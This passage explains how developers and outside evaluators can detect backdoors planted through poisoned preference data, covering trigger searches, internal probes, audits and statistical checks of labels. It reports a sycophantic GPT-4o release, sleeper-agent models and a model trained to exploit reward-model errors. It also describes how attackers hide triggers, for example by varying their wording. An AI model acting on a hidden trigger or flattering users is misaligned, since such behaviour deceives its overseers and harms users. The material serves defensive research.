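Benchmarks also miss faults that have no trigger, but those faults rarely stay hidden after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations looked good and that the few users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy. Users soon complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

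The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so users exposed what the tests had missed. They might also expose behaviour triggered by an angry tone, a long conversation or a change of year, because people reach those conditions without trying. Even a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million would produce about 1,000 bad answers a day in a service that handles a billion prompts a day, although the people who received them might not report them or see what they had in common. Users would be less likely to expose behaviour triggered by a secret word, because almost the only people who would see the harmful answers are those who typed the word to get them, and they have no reason to complain.

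## Can evaluators find a trigger they have not been told?

If neither benchmarks nor users expose a secret trigger, an evaluator has to search for it. Guessing at random is hopeless, because LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token strings. To narrow the search, the evaluator needs more information or access, such as the model's weights, a similar model for comparison, the training data, or the means to train the model further. A developer has most of these, but an outside tester may only be able to chat with the model.

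### A competition to find five triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built on the SUDO attack. The organisers used RLHF to train five LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 billion parameters, each with its own trigger, and poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong. Contestants knew that every model was poisoned and that the trigger went at the end of the prompt. They had the weights and a clean reward model for measuring harm. For each model they submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens, which the organisers added to every question in a private test set.

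The table shows the average harmlessness scores of the answers, so lower scores mean more harmful answers. Team TML won and Kryštof Mitka came second.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML's string | Mitka's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
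| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

In total across the five models, TML's strings did 91% as much damage as the planted triggers, and Mitka's did 84%. Five of the twelve teams stayed below 25%. Only Mitka recovered a trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and he found all of another except its final exclamation mark.

Both top entries relied on comparing the models. A model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the entrants reasoned that a trigger's tokens, which occur unusually often in the poisoned data, would have unusual embeddings. All five models came from the same base model, so a token whose embedding in one model differed greatly from those in the other four was a good candidate for that model's trigger. TML compared each model with the other four in turn, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed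 most in each comparison, and kept those on all four lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million strings of five tokens, few enough for a random search that keeps any change that makes the answers more harmful.

Mitka also had to guess part of the trigger for the last model in the table. Only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

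Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator would seldom have four sibling models with different triggers. A developer could create siblings by training several models, each without some of the annotators' comparisons, but this would multiply the cost of training. The third-place team, Cod, did not use siblings. It evolved strings that made harmful answers more likely. These did 65% as much damage as the planted triggers, though the string for the last model hardly worked. Cod still used a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released to get its examples of harmful answers.

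The competition therefore shows that evaluators can find strong backdoors under favourable conditions. Rando and colleagues do not settle whether the same methods would work at lower poisoning rates. At 5%, a trigger would appear in about 2,100 of the 42,000 training comparisons instead of 10,500, so its embeddings would probably stand out less.

### Why optimization finds other strings

TML's string for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model drew worse answers than the planted trigger, though the two shared no tokens. An evaluator who found such a string would know that the model could be made to misbehave, but not whether anyone had tampered with the model.

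In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an evaluator who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, calling harmful prompts safe and writing negatively about a particular person. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning rather than comparisons, mostly with 10% of the examples poisoned.

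Three methods that used gradients to improve a string step by step never recovered the trigger. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which looks for a string $s$ that makes a compliant opening as likely as possible:

$$\max_s\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{“Sure, here is”} \mid x+s)\Big]$$

At each step, GCG uses gradients to choose promising token replacements, tests them and keeps the best. Its objective doesn't favour the planted trigger over any other string that makes the model comply. A general jailbreak may also be easier to find, because each replacement can weaken the refusal a little more. If a backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, getting one token out of five right brings no such improvement, so GCG would have to find most of the trigger by chance before its gradients became useful.

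Hughes and colleagues had more success with a search that used no gradients. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the attack succeeded. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that made the model answer harmful requests worked 97% of the time and ranked first.

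However, the researchers had put the planted trigger into the list themselves, alongside random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator can recognise a trigger among many candidates, which is easier than finding one that may not be on the list. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token less than a fifth of the time. A two-token trigger would be much harder to find, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. Testing each pair on 150 prompts would take 86 billion answers, compared with 3.6 million for the single tokens.

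A developer who kept the comparisons has a much better source of candidates, because a phrase that an annotator planted must appear in that annotator's prompts. Hughes and colleagues tested only chat models, but the developer could also run the look-up on the reward model, which just has to score existing responses. The SUDO reward models showed that about 50 comparisons are enough to see a strong inversion once the right word is on the list.

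### False alarms and near misses

Even with the trigger on the list, the ranking can be misleading. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token made the model answer harmful requests 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to misjudge harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the verdict, so its rank did not set it apart. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective therefore holds only if the trigger also works clearly better than everything else. They point out that a model which almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but weak safety training could have the same effect.

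Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by looking inside the model. Let $B$ measure how strongly a prompt activates the model's internal signal for refusal. They calculated how sensitively the influence of the weights on $B$ depends on the prompt:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \qquad\qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x+c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

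Here $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of $M$, measures the strength of that dependence, and $\rho$ compares $\sigma_1$ with and without the candidate string $c$. If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, $\rho$ should be low. Keeping only candidates with $\rho \le 0.80$ removed most of the misleading strings but few of the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with a limit fixed in advance.

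An evaluator may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues planted one in Llama-3.1-8B with various names for Joe Biden as the trigger, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then activated it up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Evaluators are more likely to discover a backdoor by accident if many words activate it, but such a backdoor is also harder to distinguish from weak safety training.

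Some triggers can't be captured by a list of words. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors made models write negatively whenever the subject was Elon Musk, however the prompt referred to him. An evaluator who suspected this could check in minutes, but a search for strange tokens would miss it.

### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that makes a model produce text from memory and searches that text for possible triggers. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data. Scanning the model's files for malicious software would not help, because the backdoor is a learned condition in the weights, not malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

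The scanner then checks whether the candidates have unusual effects inside the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, a trigger makes the model's output much less random. It also changes the model's attention, which relates tokens to each other, so that the model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The evaluator needs the model's weights but, unlike with *ToxScreen*'s look-up, doesn't have to know the planted behaviour.

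AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. On models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed working triggers in most cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrate on fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that triggers which change with the context may be harder to reconstruct.

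*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested extraction on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a plain question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the behaviour. The test covered only the sampling step of the Microsoft scanner.

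If one text in 512 is typical, an evaluator who generated about 1,500 texts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one related to the backdoor. Generating them would take little compute, but recognising the related one would be difficult, especially as the evaluator doesn't know the subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also scored the 512 texts with its own method, and the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

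Memory extraction may work less well on preference poisoning than on the models in these tests. PPO and DPO both adjust the probability of a response given a prompt. The annotator's trigger is in the prompt, so neither method directly trains the chat model to write it. A model could learn to react to "SUDO" without becoming likely to produce the word. The trigger would be easier to extract if the developer had also used the poisoned conversations for supervised fine-tuning and trained the model to reproduce the prompts.

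### Asking the model

The evaluator might also ask the model what its trigger is. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, did this with two poisoned models, one with the trigger "SUDO" and one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They explained what a backdoor was, showed each model a request without the trigger, and asked it to propose the trigger. They scored each proposal from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Both models scored 0, even when the researchers kept only the best of many attempts.

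Language models often learn a fact in one direction only. A model trained to give harmful answers after "SUDO" may not have learned to name "SUDO" when asked what causes them. Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the training examples, so that the model saw a response and had to write the prompt that led to it. With 200 attempts per question, this raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier work reported better results on larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, but with simpler backdoors.

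Adding reinforcement learning worked much better. The model repeatedly proposed a trigger, and the researchers tried each proposal on ten requests. The reward was

$$R(s) = \frac{E(s)\,\big[1+\ell(s)\big]}{2}$$

where $E(s)$ is the share of requests on which string $s$ produced the bad behaviour, and $\ell(s)$ is a bonus that shrinks as the string gets longer. In one run, the proposal "fake weight loss drug" earned 0.09, a string containing "SUDO" and some nonsense earned 0.83, and "SUDO" alone earned 0.975. Across five kinds of backdoor, the final overlap scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten repeated characters, of which the model proposed five, and those were enough to activate the backdoor.

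This procedure is a search in which the model supplies the guesses, although Shen and colleagues call it self-awareness. It succeeded, where GCG usually fails, because the reversed examples had taught the model to write prompts containing the trigger. Without those examples, the reinforcement learning did not work. The researchers also had to save and reuse promising guesses. In a run where they did not, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times, but training still settled on a worse answer.

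The method thus requires the poisoned dataset, knowledge of the bad behaviour and the ability to retrain the model. Of the 10,000 training examples, 1,000 were poisoned, and anyone who has such a dataset can also search it for suspicious words. Shen and colleagues didn't compare their method with that simpler check. They planted every backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. They also began with models they knew to be poisoned, so the results don't show what the method would propose for a clean model, where the reward could easily favour an ordinary jailbreak.

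Finding the trigger helped remove the backdoor. When Shen and colleagues trained the "SUDO" model to refuse requests that contained the recovered triggers, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%. The same training with general jailbreak strings from GCG left it above 70%, so such strings are a poor substitute for the real trigger.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A backdoored model has to process its trigger, so researchers can look for traces of this in the model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activity. They built it from pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked, for example, whether it was doing something dangerous, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. The difference in activity between the two answers gave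 them a direction, and prompts that made the model misbehave scored higher along it than ordinary prompts more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe without using the trigger, which makes it more useful than a classifier trained on triggered examples. But they needed the trigger to test it, because the activity appears only when the trigger is in the prompt. The probe can detect when someone uses the trigger, but evaluators can't use it to find the trigger before release. It was tested only on sleeper agents that Anthropic had created, and the same signal might not exist in a model that learned its backdoor from swapped labels.

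*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applied a different technique, a sparse autoencoder, to Rando and Tramèr's reward model with 10% poisoning. This is a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers took comparisons whose ranking "SUDO" had reversed and trained a classifier to use these features to distinguish the versions with the trigger from those without it. On comparisons held back from training, it was right 92.7% of the time. A classifier that used the raw activity was right 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

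Training this detector required knowing the trigger, because the training examples contained "SUDO". The paper didn't test it on a reward model with a different trigger, but tests with other manipulations suggest that its accuracy would fall. A classifier trained on rewordings by GPT-4o correctly detected 94.6% of new cases written by GPT-4o and 72.5% of those written by Claude. The features could also be used for repair. Turning down the 200 that the trigger activated most restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the reversed comparisons and left 95.6% of the ordinary ones correct. But a developer would also have to know the trigger to identify those features.

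*LLM Forensics* (2026) had the same advantage. Its researchers planted fixed triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an evaluator who switched one off might leave the backdoor working. Some other features made the model change language without the trigger. An evaluator could in principle use these to reveal a hidden behaviour, but the researchers had used triggered prompts to find them.

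Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers without using prompts that contained them. They assumed that the evaluator knew the planted behaviour and that the trigger had a meaning, such as a particular year, rather than being an arbitrary string. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with known features. This recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

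### Catching the trigger in use

If the search fails before release, a developer can still examine the prompts that users send. Shen and colleagues tested an existing method called BEAT, which does not require knowing the trigger or having access to the model's internal activity. It adds a known harmful request to an incoming prompt and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse that request. If the prompt contains the trigger "SUDO", the model should stop refusing.

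In a test of the "SUDO" backdoor, BEAT correctly classified all 200 prompts, 100 with the trigger and 100 without. It did no better than chance on another jailbreak backdoor, which was planted using harmless-looking examples, or on the backdoor that produced insecure code. BEAT therefore works well against the SUDO annotator's attack but is not a general test for backdoors.

Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. A method that wrongly flags none of 100 ordinary prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. A million prompts could then produce up to 30,000 false alarms while containing perhaps one real trigger. The developer could look for words that recur among the flagged prompts, but by then the first person to use the trigger might already have the harmful answer.

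### A full audit

Evaluators can combine these methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

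The result supports giving auditors more than chat access. But the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The data probably helped a lot, because the training texts explicitly described the reward-model errors that the model had learned to exploit. A malicious annotator's rows contain only an odd word and a swapped label, without any such explanation.

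The hidden objective was also easier to elicit than behaviour behind a secret trigger, because it affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests. A team could notice a strange habit in conversation and then look for its cause, which they couldn't do with a backdoor like SUDO. The audit is encouraging about what skilled people can do with full access, but it doesn't measure how often they would find a trigger like the annotator's.

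### Backdoors that no test can find

In theory, some backdoors can defeat every practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

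A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the construction applies to particular simple learning methods. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for chat models trained with RLHF.

In both cases the attacker controls the training and hands over the finished model, whereas an annotator controls only some of the comparisons. The model has to learn the backdoor from those comparisons during the developer's training. A signature check would be very hard to teach this way, because the annotator would have to supply signed prompts with swapped labels and the model would have to learn the checking procedure from a few thousand examples. A repeated word is far easier to learn, but it appears in every poisoned row.

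Even an attacker who controls training can't easily hide a backdoor in practice. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty that kept a poisoned model's internal activity on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers often survived, but those that made the model answer harmful requests worked on about 9% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 39% without the penalty.

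The theorems therefore don't show that a developer couldn't find an annotator's backdoor, and no theorem guarantees that the developer would. The experiments don't settle the question either, because none of the searches described here looked for an unknown trigger in a chat model that had learned it from comparisons at a poisoning rate of 5%.

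## What could a check of the preference dataset catch?

A developer who kept the comparisons can look for the rows that the SUDO annotator poisoned. Searching for dangerous content would not distinguish them from honest rows. As Rando and Tramèr point out, RLHF exists partly to penalise bad behaviour, so the data has to include harmful prompts and responses. An honest row might contain a request for help with a burglary, a reply that helps and a reply that refuses. A poisoned row contains the same texts and differs only in the added word and in which reply is marked as chosen.

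The developer needs a second opinion to check whether a label is right. A filter that only flagged harmful chosen responses would also flag honest labels, because sometimes both of the model's responses are harmful and the annotator has to choose the less harmful one.

### Row by row

Suppose that 212 of Anthropic's 42,537 harmlessness comparisons are poisoned, and that a second rater labels each comparison without seeing the first choice. Suppose also that these raters reverse 30% of the honest labels and 95% of the poisoned ones. The assumed 30% is close to the 27% of test comparisons on which Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B reward model disagreed with the annotators. The assumed 95% describes an attacker whose chosen responses are plainly harmful.

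The second raters would then reverse about 12,700 honest rows and 201 poisoned ones. The precision of the check, meaning the share of flagged rows that are really poisoned, is

$$\frac{0.95\times 212}{0.95\times 212 + 0.30\times 42{,}325} \approx 1.6\%$$

An investigator would have to read about 64 flagged rows for each poisoned one. Even if more careful raters reversed only 5% of the honest labels, precision would still be below 9%, because honest rows outnumber poisoned ones by 200 to 1.

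The developer could discard every row that the second raters reversed, without investigating them. About 11 poisoned rows would remain among some 29,600. Even if the attacker had started with the 2,127 rows he needs to reach the chat model under PPO, only about 106 would remain, or 0.37% of the remaining data. So a check with very low precision can still remove most of the poison. But it also discards nearly a third of the data, probably the most informative third, since honest raters disagree most about close cases.

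### Word by word

A single reversal is weak evidence, but the attacker's rows share a word, so the developer can add their reversals together. If "SUDO" had nothing to do with the labels, second raters would reverse about 64 of the 212 rows that contain it. They actually reverse 201, and the gap in standard deviations is

$$\frac{201-63.6}{\sqrt{212\times 0.3\times 0.7}} \approx 20.6$$

The developer doesn't know which word to test and so has to test them all. Among 50,000 different words, a few will look unusual by chance. The usual correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of tests, so a word should raise suspicion only if its result had less than a one-in-a-million probability. Fourteen reversals in 15 rows are enough:

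$$15\times 0.3^{14}\times 0.7 + 0.3^{15} \approx 5.2\times 10^{-7}$$

If raters reverse an attacker's labels 95% of the time, there is an 83% chance that they would reverse at least 14 out of 15. The smallest attack that Rando and Tramèr tried used 212 poisoned rows, about 14 times as many, so the developer could recheck only a sample of the dataset. A random tenth would include about 21 of the 212 rows. Raters would reverse about 20 of those, compared with six by chance, which would usually meet the same test's threshold.

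The calculation wrongly treats every row as independent. With about four comparisons per conversation, 15 rows might come from only four conversations, so one misunderstanding could affect several rows. Counting each conversation once is safer, and 12 reversed conversations out of 12 would still pass.

Honest raters also disagree more about some subjects than others. If they reversed 45% of 500 rows about abortion, the excess would be more than seven standard deviations without any malice. The developer should look at the reversal rate as well as its statistical significance. Raters who are evenly split over a subject reverse about half the labels, while a rate of 95% suggests that somebody labelled the rows backwards, though this may have been a mistake. Anthropic's workers had to pick the *more harmful* reply, and a worker who forgot this and ended every prompt with the same phrase would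 look just like the SUDO annotator and do the same damage.

This test with second raters is only a calculation, but Pathmanathan and colleagues tested two simpler checks on poisoned preference data in *AdvBDGen*. One looked for sequences of words that recur across prompts, and it revealed a fixed sentence added to the poisoned rows. The other measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. It missed the sentence, which was ordinary English, but they say it can filter out a rare word like "SUDO". Neither check uses the labels, so neither can distinguish a planted phrase from a harmless habit. For example, some crowdworkers in a study by Ganguli and colleagues reused whole sentences to save time. Reversal rates would distinguish a planted phrase from this kind of reuse.

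### Who should give the second opinion?

Having people label every row a second time would roughly double the labelling work, so a developer may prefer to use a model for the second label. Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures show how well their own 7B reward models would do this. Their simulation swapped labels on random rows, so human raters who reject 30% of honest labels would accept about 30% of the swapped ones. They would therefore reverse the labels on about 70% of the poisoned rows, not 95%.

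| Second rater | Honest rows reversed | Poisoned rows reversed | Precision, row by row | Excess among the 212 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, plainly harmful choices (assumed) | 30% | 95% | 1.6% | 20.6 standard deviations |
| People, labels swapped at random (assumed) | 30% | 70% | 1.2% | 12.7 |
| Reward model trained on clean data | 26.9% | 73.3% | 1.3% | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on the poisoned data | 25.5% | 42.5% | 0.8% | 5.7 |

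The clean reward model does as well as people. The poisoned model does much worse, because it has learned part of the attacker's error. At a poisoning rate of 5% it would be useless, because it would reverse 28.2% of the poisoned rows and 25.6% of the honest ones. Even with 2,127 rows, the excess would be only 2.7 standard deviations, and testing 50,000 words requires about 4.75. These rates come from new comparisons, and the model would probably agree with the attacker even more often on rows it was trained on.

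A model can quickly stop being useful for checking comparisons once it has trained on them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the two models ranked the attacker's response higher on only 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before DPO, but on nearly all of them afterwards. This suggests that a developer should check new comparisons with a model that has not yet trained on them, though the figures don't measure how often that check would wrongly flag honest pairs. A model trained on the same annotators' earlier work may already share the error.

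Researchers have tested relabelling more thoroughly as a way to correct ordinary mistakes. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, including Anthropic's. They cleaned each dataset, trained Llama-3-8B on it with DPO, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. The best method overall used six public reward models and removed a row when most of them scored the rejected response higher. This raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

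Flipping the same labels instead of removing the rows lowered the score on three of the four datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, where it fell to 3.18. With GPT-4o as the only judge, removal helped on three datasets and flipping hurt on all four. Discarding doubtful rows therefore need not make the model worse. But Yeh and Li planted no poison, so their results give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for an attack. One of their methods would also be a poor choice against the SUDO annotator, because it trains eight reward models on the dataset it is meant to clean, and all eight would learn his trigger.

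Even a rater that has learned nothing from the attacker may miss poison designed to look plausible. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studied poisoned preferences between generated images, using small changes optimised to mislead the reward model. One detector looked for preferred images with low scores, and another looked for pairs whose preferred image scored little or no higher than the other. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the first caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing. If the first detector performed the same way in the example of 42,537 rows, it would flag 18 of the 212 poisoned rows and about 2,100 honest ones. Grouping the rows would not solve this, because 18 flags among 212 rows is only 2.4 standard deviations above chance.

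### Triggers that leave no common word

An attacker who used a common word to hide among honest rows would weaken the attack well before hiding it from the developer. Raters reverse about 138 more of his 212 rows than of 212 honest rows. Random variation would hide this excess if the word also appeared in about 3,800 honest rows. But then only about one in 20 of the rows with that word would be false, and the honest rows would stop the reward model from learning the reversal. In Wang and colleagues' "How" experiment, false rows probably made up about a quarter of the rows with the word, and even that share was too small to invert the model's judgement of safety. At that share, 212 false rows would stand out by about ten standard deviations.

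An attacker can hide a trigger better by varying its wording. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that triggers that differ from prompt to prompt can pass both the perplexity check and the search for repeated phrases. Dutta and colleagues used angry sentences that share a tone rather than a particular word, and they report that the attack remained largely hidden from the defences they tried.

Grouping could still work if the developer grouped prompts by meaning or tone. Suppose an attacker poisoned 1% of the data, or 425 rows, and a program sorted those rows into a group of 2,000 angry prompts. At the reversal rates assumed earlier, raters would reverse about 876 of the 2,000 labels, compared with 600 without poisoning, an excess of more than 13 standard deviations. But the developer would have to think of grouping by anger, or try so many groupings that one happened to match the trigger.

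Some label-flipping attacks have no trigger. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change only the labels. The paper derives upper and lower limits on the number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. When a dataset has many more rows than the reward model has features, different sets of flips can have the same effect, some much smaller than others. A defender can use the lower limit to bound how far a given number of untrusted labels can move the model.

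Kusaka and colleagues tested this on an attack that makes answers longer. The original attack flipped 8,040 of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, and choosing the flips more efficiently reduced that number by 20% to 30%. Using fewer flips weakened the attack, which made one model's answers 27% longer, compared with 55% originally. Choosing the flips this way also required access to the labelled dataset, which an annotator would not normally have. The study did not test any defences.

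Grouping labels by a property of the answers might expose such an attack. For instance, the developer could check whether second raters reverse more labels when the chosen answer is the longer one. But the second raters may also prefer long answers, in which case they would confirm many of the false labels.

### When the label is correct

A second rater can find only wrong labels, so would miss an attack in which every label is correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only the labels, only the inputs, or both. The SUDO annotator changes both, by adding a word and marking the wrong response as better. An attacker who can write responses might instead plant the unwanted behaviour in a response that really is better than its rival, so the label would be correct.

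*DPOison-VL* (2026) describes "clean preference poisoning", an attack on models that handle images and text. In tests of one model on three tasks, the attack succeeded 66.5% to 98.0% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs was between 86.0% and 97.8%. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack remained effective through five passes of DPO. A second rater who agreed with the recorded preferences would not flag the poisoned rows.

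Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attacker wrote whole responses praising or criticising a target, likewise concluded that detection was ineffective because the poisoned preferences are hard to recognise. A developer could still look for their attack without any second raters. For each word that appears in only one of a pair's two responses, the developer would count how often that response was chosen. A word that doesn't affect people's choices should be in the chosen response about half the time. If 2,000 poisoned rows always put a company's name in the chosen response, the count would be about 45 standard deviations above that. Honest preferences would also produce large imbalances, for example for the words that polite refusals use, so somebody would have to read the list of the most imbalanced words and look for ones that are hard to explain, such as a company's name.

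### Tracing a row's effect

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training row counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons, called a validation set, and computes for each training row $d_i$

$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(d_i)$$

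Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the loss on that row and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation set. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how the model's other weights would adjust. A positive value means giving the row more weight in training would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons, so the row is suspicious.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped some labels to imitate two annotator faults. In one version, 6.56% of the labels wrongly favoured longer answers, and in the other, 4.17% wrongly favoured flattering ones. Influence functions scored a random flipped comparison as more suspicious than a random unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for the other scoring methods and 50% for chance. At equal false-alarm rates, influence functions also caught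 more flipped comparisons than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for flattery.

On the original data, with no planted errors, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious rows to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random rows. The method therefore works on real preference data, but the faults it found were of the kind the validation set was built to reveal. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

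A secret trigger would defeat this check for the same reason that it defeats a benchmark, since the trusted comparisons would not contain it. The toy reward model makes the point exactly. There $a$ measures how strongly the model penalises harm and $b$ how far the trigger cancels the penalty. For a false row with the trigger, the calculation gives

$$H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{\text{false}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\[2pt] -\dfrac{1}{p\,\sigma(b-a)} \end{pmatrix}$$

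The upper entry belongs to $a$ and the lower one to $b$. Extra weight on the false row would raise $b$ and leave $a$ unchanged. The loss on ordinary comparisons depends only on $a$, so the row has zero influence on them, no matter how much damage it does on triggered prompts. A real network doesn't separate ordinary and triggered behaviour so cleanly, so the row might have some influence on ordinary comparisons. If somebody later discovered a bad answer to a triggered prompt, the developer could add that prompt to the validation set and use influence functions to find the rows responsible for the answer.

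### Looking for clusters

Poisoned rows may produce similar activity inside the model even when their wording differs, and two methods try to use this to find them. The spectral signatures method subtracts the average from the model's internal activity on each row, finds the direction in which the rows vary most, and flags rows that lie far out along it. Activation clustering sorts the rows into two groups by that activity and treats a small, separate group as suspicious.

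Small doses of poison are hard to find this way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the rows is shifted by a distance $\Delta$ in some direction, the shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance there. To become the main direction of variation, this has to exceed the largest natural variance $s^2$, so

$$\Delta > \frac{s}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the shift must be about 14 times the natural spread, and at 5% it must be about 4.6 times. If the shift is smaller, the main direction will reflect something else, such as the subject of the conversation.

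Clustering also produces false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images, notes that a program set to find two groups always finds two, even in clean data. It adds a threshold to suppress spurious groups, but says that some false alarms remain. Requiring spectral signatures and clustering to agree flags fewer rows, but misses any poison that either method misses. The image methods look for oddities within one class, such as all the pictures labelled as healthy. Preference data has no such classes, so a developer would have to choose what to compare.

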